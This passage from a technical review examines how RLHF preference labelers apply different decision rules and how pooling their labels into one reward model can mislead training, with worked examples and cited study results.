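Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that engineers should bring labelers closer to the rule that the algorithm assumes. Researchers usually look instead for a choice model that describes people better, but such a model will always miss some differences between people. Even if a model were perfect, an engineer might prefer labels that follow a different rule, one that is easier to compute or reveals the rewards with less data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that influencing labelers in this way doesn't change their values, only how they turn those values into choices.

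If this worked, it would solve much of the problem of mixed rules, because the engineer could learn the rewards from all the labels without estimating how many labelers use each rule. Christiano and colleagues had already tried something similar when they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip.

Even after training in the delivery game, about a quarter of the labels did not match the rule that people had just learned. A weak intervention may also create a mixture of rules where there was none. If nine people all judge by regret and a new question leads five of them to judge by partial return, the dataset will contain two rules.

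Training people in a rule also roughly doubles the time they take to finish, so the researchers paid each person $7.50 in the experiment on training and $3.75 in the later one on wording, which involved no training. At 50 labels per person, that is about 15 cents a label with training and 8 cents without it, before counting people who fail the comprehension test. Knox and colleagues' results suggest that buying twice as many untrained labels for the same money might be better when the assumed rule already fits people fairly well.

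A harder problem is that the researchers taught everyone the rewards, even in the new game. This let them check whether subjects followed the rule, but it also meant subjects didn't need to consult their own values. Outside such a game, a question about "immediate outcomes" might change what people care about as well as how far ahead they look. For example, someone comparing two replies to a person in distress might start to value comfort over useful advice. The engineer couldn't detect this change because she wouldn't know the labeler's values in advance.

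Subjects trained to use regret said they agreed with their rule more often than subjects trained to use partial return did. When the researchers asked how often they agreed, the regret group averaged 6.3 out of 7 and the partial return group averaged 4.2. In the experiment with the new game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. Partial return was easier to teach, but many of the subjects who learned it did not think it always picked the better path.

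Whether this matters depends on what labelers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: labelers may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority as representatives of the public. Designers who only want their own judgment extended can reasonably dictate the rule, but if labelers represent the public, teaching them a rule they disagree with undermines the reason for asking them.

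Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest using their methods to collect several datasets under different rules. In a lottery, for example, only labels based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and only labels based on regret show that buying a ticket is a poor decision. Mixed rules would then be useful, because the engineer would know which rule each group of labelers had been taught and could fit one reward function to all the groups. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it depends on people following regret when outcomes involve luck, which the fifth experiment failed to get them to do.

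### How labelers read the instructions

People who label text usually judge complete answers, and partial return, regret and the change in expected return agree on those. Their disagreements are therefore weak evidence about which of these rules they use. The disagreements do show other possible causes, which an engineer would have to rule out before concluding that labelers of text use different rules.

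Labelers decide differently partly because they understand the question differently. Coyne gives examples of wordings that suggest different roles. "Which best fits company policy?" asks labelers to apply someone else's standard, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks them to predict other people's opinions. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks them to make a decision about the system. A labeler could answer yes to the second question and no to the third without changing her values. Coyne makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

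Written principles leave room for interpretation too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) defines discretion as labelers' freedom in applying a list of principles. If every principle favours the same answer, there is consensus and labelers need no discretion. If two principles favour different answers, or none favours either, labelers have to decide for themselves. For example, when a user asks how to identify wild mushrooms, a helpfulness principle might favour a detailed answer and a safety principle might favour a warning. A labeler who prefers the warning gives priority to safety, and so differs in values from one who prefers the detailed answer.

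*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses these results and reports that a large part of the training data consists of cases where the principles conflict or don't favor either response. Labelers also disagree when all the principles favor the same response, which suggests that some of them misread or ignore the principles.

More detailed instructions won't necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts. More specific principles conflict less but may apply to fewer pairs. Training every labeler to judge by regret would leave the same difficulty, because labelers would still have to decide what counts as a good outcome.

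### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Labelers' explanations can show why they disagree when their labels can't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model answers to invented mental health prompts. After spending 90 minutes learning and practising the scales together, the psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as empathy, correctness and severity of harm, and explained their judgments in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes.

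Only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings came from differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about answers that risked punishing behaviour linked to ADHD (0.46 points).

The experts agreed least on whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist, whom the paper calls Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In the interviews, Expert C explained giving high marks only if the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They read the criterion differently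 partly because they disagreed about what such systems should do.

This difference would mostly disappear if the psychiatrists compared answers instead of rating each one. Expert C gave 92% of answers the same mark, so about 85% of random pairs would be tied on this criterion. A strict rater lowers both scores in a pair, which doesn't affect the choice between them. Low agreement on ratings therefore overstates how much people would disagree about preferences.

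The psychiatrists' broader reasons come closer to decision rules. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead a person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that an answer that suits one cultural community may be wrong for another. Expert B was predicting an answer's effects, much like a labeler who judges by expected outcomes. But a psychiatrist who judged only the text and valued warmth might give the same ratings as Expert B.

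The psychiatrists gave their reasons in interviews after finishing all the ratings, so they may have constructed some of those reasons afterwards. With only three people, the study can't show how common each approach is. It does show that experts with the same instructions can consistently apply different standards. An engineer who saw only the ratings could mistake this for noise, different values or different rules.

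*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for disagreement over text. Labelers choose differently because they value accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. This partly explains the psychiatrists' disagreement, but Expert C's marks also depended on what the criterion meant.

### Knowing that a system will learn from the answer

People may also choose differently when they know their choices will train a system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The study had five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts between $1 and $6, according to a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when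 training AI* (2024).

In one study, some participants were told that their choices would train an AI to make offers. They were more willing than the others to give up money to reject an unfair offer, even when they wouldn't face the trained AI themselves. They remained more willing in a later session, after being told that their choices would no longer train anything.

These participants seem to have considered what the AI ought to learn, not only what an offer was worth to them. This resembles judging by expected outcomes, except that the outcome is the system's future behaviour, which lies outside the game. Preference labelers usually know that they are training a system, so the same concern could affect their choices. Some may choose the answer they like, while others choose the answer they want the system to give everyone. The study used offers of money rather than text, so how many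 labelers do this is unknown.

A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), reports three more experiments on whether people think carefully when they make such choices. Some participants were told that they would train an AI to respond to proposals in a follow-up session. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting would have earned them more, both immediately and later. Treiman, Ho and Kool take this as a sign that people relied on intuition, but a person who had thought carefully and decided to teach the AI to be fair would have made the same choices.

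### The same question on another day

Some disagreement comes from people who don't give stable answers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person rated the same or similar material more than once. They found that some labelers are more inconsistent than others, as described in the first section. They also measured how large the inconsistency is, and counted ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

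In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) were inconsistent, but the median labeler's rate was 56%. Both figures can be right only if labelers with low rates supplied most of the pairs, so estimates of how unstable labelers are depend on whether one counts pairs or people.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the corresponding figure was 36% of 673 pairs. But in more than half of these pairs, the researchers expected the two prompts to differ in harm. Among the 281 pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

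Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the language model were identical. They judged that the labeler had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. They attributed four others to mistakes in doing the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. One labeler rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 points, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions can't be generalized to all labels.

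The 14 cases in the second group matter for decision rules because a labeler's standard may change between labels. A neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and she may notice one quality on one day and the other on the next. A latent class model with one rule per person would not capture this change.

Inconsistent answers can skew a dataset in one direction. In PluriHarms, labelers with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the rest. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Background, political views and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so an engineer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent labelers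 in advance.

These are ratings, as with the psychiatrists, so a person who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the alternative both times.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, also hypothesize that stressful work gradually changes what labelers prefer, and they present a plan for testing this. Suppose labelers choose the more emotional reply 50% of the time when rested and 70% when strained. If half the labels come from strained people, the overall rate is 60%, and more labels from the same workplace won't bring it back to 50%. This effect would be hard to distinguish from a change of rule, since both could affect many labelers at once.

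### The mix in an ordinary pool

The experiments show that researchers can shift the rule a group of people appears to use, at least towards partial return. All four attempts to encourage partial return succeeded, and three of them raised matches by more than 20 percentage points. Only two of the five attempts to encourage regret succeeded, largely because untreated people were already closer to it. If instructions can shift people this much, the mix of rules in a dataset depends on the interface and the question as well as on who the labelers are.

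None of these studies measures how many labelers in an ordinary pool use each rule. The experiments with games report group averages. The studies of text find lasting differences between people, but judgments of complete answers can't show which of the three rules anyone used.

Some datasets also don't include each labeler's answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, at first contained only the average score from five labelers, and that its creators added the individual ratings later.

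Eye tracking could help show which rule a labeler uses, without any assumption about noise. In the delivery game, a labeler who judges by partial return needs to look only at the squares the van crosses. One who judges by the change in expected return also has to look at the destination, and one who judges by regret has to consider the roads the van could have taken. Response times would be a cruder measure, because a slow answer may mean either that a labeler is looking ahead or that she finds the pair difficult. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report how long people took to complete the whole study, but not how long they took to make each choice.

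Their public datasets can be used to test the latent class models described earlier. An engineer could combine the labels from the ten people trained on partial return with those from the ten trained on regret, hide which training each person received, and see whether the model correctly groups the people by their training. If 50 labels per person aren't enough to separate people who have just learned different rules, they are unlikely to be enough for labelers who have had no training.

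## What a pooled model gets wrong

Engineers who don't know which rule each labeler uses usually fit one model to everyone's labels. The trained system can then make a decision that is wrong for every labeler, even if they all share the same reward function.

### A good gamble that looks bad

Pair B from the first section shows how this happens. The gamble yields 20 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so it is worth 1.1 on average, and the safe option yields 0. Suppose 80% of labelers judge by outcome and 20% by regret. "Outcome" covers both partial return and the change in expected return, which agree here. Labelers compare the safe option with won gambles and with lost gambles, but never compare a won gamble with a lost one.

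The engineer assumes everyone judges by outcome. For each result, she infers the reward that would produce the observed choice rate. For a win, that reward is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$.

| Labelers | Choose won gamble | Choose lost gamble | Inferred reward for a win | Inferred reward for a loss | Inferred value of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judge by outcome | 1.00 | 0.27 | 20 | −1 | 1.1 |
| All judge by regret | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
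| 80% outcome, 20% regret | 0.95 | 0.37 | 2.9 | −0.55 | −0.20 |

The engineer correctly concludes that the gamble is worth 1.1 if she uses labels from either group alone. When she mixes the two groups' labels, she concludes that it loses 0.20 on average, so her system chooses the safe option.

Most of the error comes from the won gamble. Labelers who judge by outcome would reject it about once in 500 million comparisons, while those who judge by regret reject it a quarter of the time. Together they reject it 5% of the time, so a model with a single reward infers a prize of only 2.9. The inferred loss also shrinks, but not enough to offset the smaller prize.

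If the engineer could average the labelers' scores instead of their choice rates, she would get 16.2 for a win and −0.58 for a loss. The gamble would again be worth 1.1.

How many labelers have to judge by regret for this to happen? Let $q$ be their share, and let $k$ be the labelers' sensitivity, which multiplies every difference in score. The engineer's system plays safe when

$$0.1\,\ell\big[(1-q)\,\sigma(20k)+q\,\sigma(1.1k)\big]+0.9\,\ell\big[(1-q)\,\sigma(-k)+q\,\sigma(1.1k)\big]<0,$$

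where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function and $\ell(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is its inverse.

| Sensitivity $k$ | Regret shares that lead to the wrong action |
|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 0 to 37% |
| 1 (as above) | 0.05% to 34% |
| 0.5 | 5% to 21% |
| 0.25 | None |

The problem gets worse when labelers rarely make mistakes, because they then choose a slightly better option almost as reliably as a much better one. Their choice rates therefore provide little information about how much better the option is.

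The lower limits assume unlimited data. If one labeler in 2,000 judged by regret, an engineer with 1,000 labels on the won gamble would probably see no rejections, so she would infer an enormous prize. If 5% judged by regret, she would see about 12 rejections and infer a prize of 4.4.

Careless labelers can cause the same failure. If everyone judged by outcome but 10% of answers were random, the rate for the won gamble would again be 0.95, and a model without a term for random answers would value the gamble at −0.50. Adding such a term, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't reliably solve the problem of mixed rules. With a 10% error term, the engineer would choose correctly if 20% of labelers judged by regret, but not if 25% did.

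### When everyone judges by regret

The second row of the table is an example of a general result. If all labelers judge by regret and the engineer assumes partial return, she learns the advantage of each action and mistakes it for a reward. Knox and colleagues studied when this matters in longer tasks.

When the advantages are exact, a system that treats them as rewards can collect at most 0 from any state, and it reaches 0 only by always taking the best action.

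The mistake can even speed up training, because the system finds out at each step whether its action was good. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, on 100 random grids. It learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated labels than from the true rewards. But this training is unnecessary, since the system could just take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

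Estimated advantages are less safe, because labels on segments of equal length can't reveal an error that is the same in every estimate. In pair A, each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and each step away has −2. Suppose the engineer's estimates are all too high by 1.2. The estimates are then 1.2 for a step towards the goal and −0.8 for a step away, which add up to 0.4 per round trip. A system that treats these estimates as rewards will walk back and forth and never finish the task, although one that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage will still walk straight to the goal.

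Knox and colleagues recommend including segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps. On 30 random grids, this moved the estimated advantage of the best action closer to 0. Systems that treated advantages as rewards performed poorly without such segments. When the segments were included, these systems did worse than systems that used the advantages directly, "but not catastrophically so."

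Knox and colleagues reach that conclusion in the published version of the paper, where they also warn that estimation errors can still bias a system towards finishing a task or avoiding its end.

The direction of this bias depends on loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If the estimated advantages around some loop sum to more than 0, the system repeats it forever. If every loop sums to less than 0, the system ends the task as soon as that gives a higher total than continuing, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. Treating advantages as rewards changed performance in only 75 runs, and the loop sums correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them. The researchers don't know what determines whether a loop's sum is positive, so an engineer can't assume the bias will be harmless.

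Later work sometimes leaves out these conditions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* cites the paper for the claim that maximising the mistaken reward still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. That claim is guaranteed to hold only if the best action in every state has an estimated advantage of exactly 0.

All the labels in these experiments came from simulated labelers who judged by regret, so the results don't cover a mixture. Marklund and Van Roy's comparison of assumed and actual rules doesn't cover one either, because all its labelers share one rule. But the mathematics helps explain why mixtures are different. An action's advantage equals its expected reward plus the expected change in optimal value, and adding any fraction of that change to the rewards leaves the best policy the same. Averaging exact rewards and exact advantages in any proportion would therefore also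 leave it the same. A pooled model averages choice probabilities instead, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

### Attitudes to risk in three countries

Allowing for two decision rules can also change what researchers conclude from real choices about what people want. Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor (2005), in *Choice Under Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, studied 531 people in poor communities in Ethiopia, India and Uganda. Each person chose between two lotteries eight times, and the researchers then played one of the chosen lotteries for real money.

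They compared expected utility with prospect theory, as Harrison and Rutström did with students in Florida. Since nobody could lose money, the theories differed only in that prospect theory lets people distort the probabilities. Both theories gave an amount of money $x$ the utility

$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. A positive $r$ means each extra dollar is worth less than the last, which makes people averse to risk, and a negative $r$ means the opposite.

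When Harrison and colleagues fitted either theory alone to all the choices, they found moderate risk aversion. When they let each theory explain some of the choices, expected utility accounted for 46% of them (95% confidence interval 36% to 56%). The $r$ for expected utility rose to 0.80, and the $r$ for prospect theory became negative.

The last two columns of the table illustrate these numbers by giving the sure amount worth as much as an even chance of $2.50 or nothing. The first of these columns uses the probabilities as people distort them, and the second uses the true probabilities.

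| Model | $r$ | Sure amount, distorted probabilities | Sure amount, true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for all choices | 0.54 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| Prospect theory for all choices | 0.55 | $0.36 | $0.54 |
| Expected utility in the mixture | 0.80 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Prospect theory in the mixture | −0.20 | $0.44 | $1.40 |

Harrison and colleagues describe the second group in the mixture as risk-loving, but this applies only to how the group values money. Its members also act as if a 50% chance were about 13%, so they would still sell the lottery for much less than its average payout of $1.25. This matters to an engineer who wants a system to pursue people's goals using the true odds. If she fitted either theory alone, she would conclude that the lottery is worth about 55 cents at those odds. If she fitted the mixture, she would conclude that it is worth 8 cents to the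 first group and $1.40 to the second.

This is evidence of different rules, but differences in values may explain part of it. The main mixture gave each theory only one $r$, so, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge, some choices that seemed to follow prospect theory may have come from people who simply like risk. When they let the $r$ for prospect theory vary with characteristics such as age, education and country, the average was still negative, at −0.16, but $r$ ranged from −0.32 in India to 0.03 in Uganda.

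### Pooling as a vote

In pair B, the pooled model gets the sizes of the rewards wrong but still ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. In other mixtures, the ranking can be wrong too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking a pooled model produces. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't available to the model, such as a labeler's values, her mood or the criterion she used. They mostly discuss values, but their theorem also covers decision rules.

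Suppose labelers compare every pair of options equally often. The theorem states that a pooled logistic model ranks the options by their average chance of beating the others:

$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of options, and an option counts as beating itself half the time. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

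A Borda count is largely unaffected by how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants makes an answer 1 point worse for each of these users and 10 points better for each low-income user. If 20% of users have low incomes, mentioning the grants makes answers 1.2 points better on average, but the chatbot learns to leave the grants out because 80% of the labels favor answers without them.

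The pooled model ranks options by their average score if labelers' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions. A mixture of rules can easily break this condition. In pair B, for example, the two groups' scores relative to the safe option differ by 18.9 for a win but only 2.1 for a loss.

The pooled ranking also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Suppose 70% of labelers rank three answers B, A, C and the other 30% rank them A, C, B. On average, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 65%, so the pooled model ranks B first. Adding a near-copy of C raises A's average to 77% and leaves B's at 70%. The model now ranks A first, although 70% of labelers still prefer B.

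Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of answers can distort the rewards learned by the standard method. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. In a test with answers and labels from language models, near-copies changed the rewards much less under their method.

They also prove that this can't solve the whole problem. With only two options and two labelers who have different values, no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward from pooled labels. Suppose labelers choose the first option 75% of the time. Both may score it 1.1 points higher, or one may score it 20 points higher while the other is indifferent. The average difference in score is 1.1 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

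### Labels collected under two instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Labelers chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

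| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious version | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The labels here were collected under two different instructions, which makes this case closer to a mixture of rules than most studies of chatbot labels. The pooled model produces a compromise that matches neither instruction.

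The cautious version estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses one near the bottom. This penalises answers on which the two criteria disagree, without needing a record of which label followed which instruction. Caution works well here because a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. It would not help in pair B, where taking the lower of the two groups' scores gives 1.1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The gamble would seem to lose 0.79 on average, so the system would still choose the safe option.

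### How much a mixed population can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off people are when a system learns from pooled labels. It assumes that everyone judges by the same rule but has different values, and that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the best achievable average utility.

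They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is how sensitive people's choices are to differences in utility. If $\beta$ is 1, the limit is 1.08. If $\beta$ is 5, so that people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, it is 2.5. As in pair B, less noise makes the problem worse, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

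Standard RLHF does worse than this limit, with at least about twice the distortion when $\beta$ is large. Engineers usually also constrain the trained model to stay close to the original, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning reaches the limit with or without this constraint. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

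A chatbot that knows something about its users can do better by giving different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-off group, their method's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

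This method requires the engineer to know which group each person belongs to. A user's account may list her language or profession, but not whether she judges by regret. The guarantees also concern the scores people compare. If some people's scores are rewards and others' are advantages, a high average score is not the same as a high average reward.

These are worst cases, and a pooled model may do little harm in practice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives that the effect of a person's label on overall welfare is the product of how far her preference on a question differs from the pooled prediction and how much welfare depends on that question. The harm is therefore concentrated on questions where the training data misrepresent people and the answers also matter after deployment.

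Labelers with the same values and decision rules can still differ in how they use a rating scale and how consistent they are. *PEBS* (2026) examines people who use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, and reports that a single reward model can be accurate overall but less accurate for individual labelers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* leaves open whether removing inconsistent labelers, or giving them less weight, would produce better reward models.

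### Mixtures fit better but don't forecast better

The best argument for pooling is that more complicated models may not predict new choices any better. Hess and van Cranenburgh found this in the data on everyday trips and vaccine choices described earlier. They fitted the models to 80% of the people, leaving out each person's last choice, and then predicted those last choices and all the choices of the remaining 20%.

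| Model | Trips: log-likelihood | Vaccines: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same tastes for everyone | −3,789 | −10,958 |
| Three latent classes | −3,019 | −9,681 |
| Continuously varying tastes | −2,605 | −9,494 |

The models with varying tastes fitted the original data far better, but the order reversed for trips by new people. The simplest model gave the highest average probability to the option people chose, followed by the latent class model. The simplest models were also slightly ahead for vaccines.

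A mixture fits well because it links each person's choices to one another. Someone who has cycled ten times probably belongs to a class that likes cycling, so her eleventh bicycle trip is unsurprising. The mixtures clearly beat the simple models in both studies only when Hess and van Cranenburgh used people's earlier choices to predict their last one.

The case against mixtures is weaker than it appears from these results, for two reasons. First, average probability favours overconfident models. If people choose an option 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% scores 0.58, and one that predicts 100% scores 0.70. Second, for vaccines, the simple models were the least accurate at predicting what share of new people would choose each type of option.

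The classes in both studies differed in tastes and not in rules, but the argument about new people also applies when rules differ. Shen and colleagues prove that a single logistic model has a minimum prediction error on a mixed population, which a more flexible reward function can't remove. A mixture of rules can't avoid this error either if it has no information about the person choosing.

### Predicting choices and choosing well

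In pair B, the pooled model predicts that a new labeler will choose the won gamble with probability 0.95 and the lost one with probability 0.37, the same as a correct mixture of rules. The mixture predicts better only when a labeler's earlier answers are available. If a labeler chose the lost gamble in four of five comparisons, the mixture predicts that she will choose it again with probability 0.67, while the pooled model still predicts 0.37.

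The pooled model predicts well enough which clip people will pick, and it is simpler. But it fails when its rewards are used to decide what a system should do, as they are in RLHF. Under its rewards, a gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least 16%, whereas 5% is enough under the true rewards. Testing the model on more labels of the same kind would not reveal this error.

A different kind of comparison would reveal the mistake. All the rules agree on a choice between the safe option and a guaranteed fee of 1, and labelers avoid the fee with probability 0.73, but the pooled model predicts 0.63. Testing a reward function on such comparisons is more informative than testing it on a random sample of the original data.

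A mixture also isn't automatically better for choosing actions. If its classes are wrong, for example because it mistakes differences in taste for differences in rule, its rewards will be wrong too. But if the engineer has several answers from each labeler and the right list of rules, the labelers who judge by regret become useful. The labelers who judge by outcome reveal that a loss is worth −1, but they choose the won gamble so reliably that the engineer can't tell a prize of 20 from a prize of 15. Those who judge by regret choose the gamble 75% of the time whether it wins or loses, which reveals that it is worth 1.1 on average. Together, the two groups reveal the prize:

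$$\frac{1.1+0.9\times 1}{0.1}=20.$$
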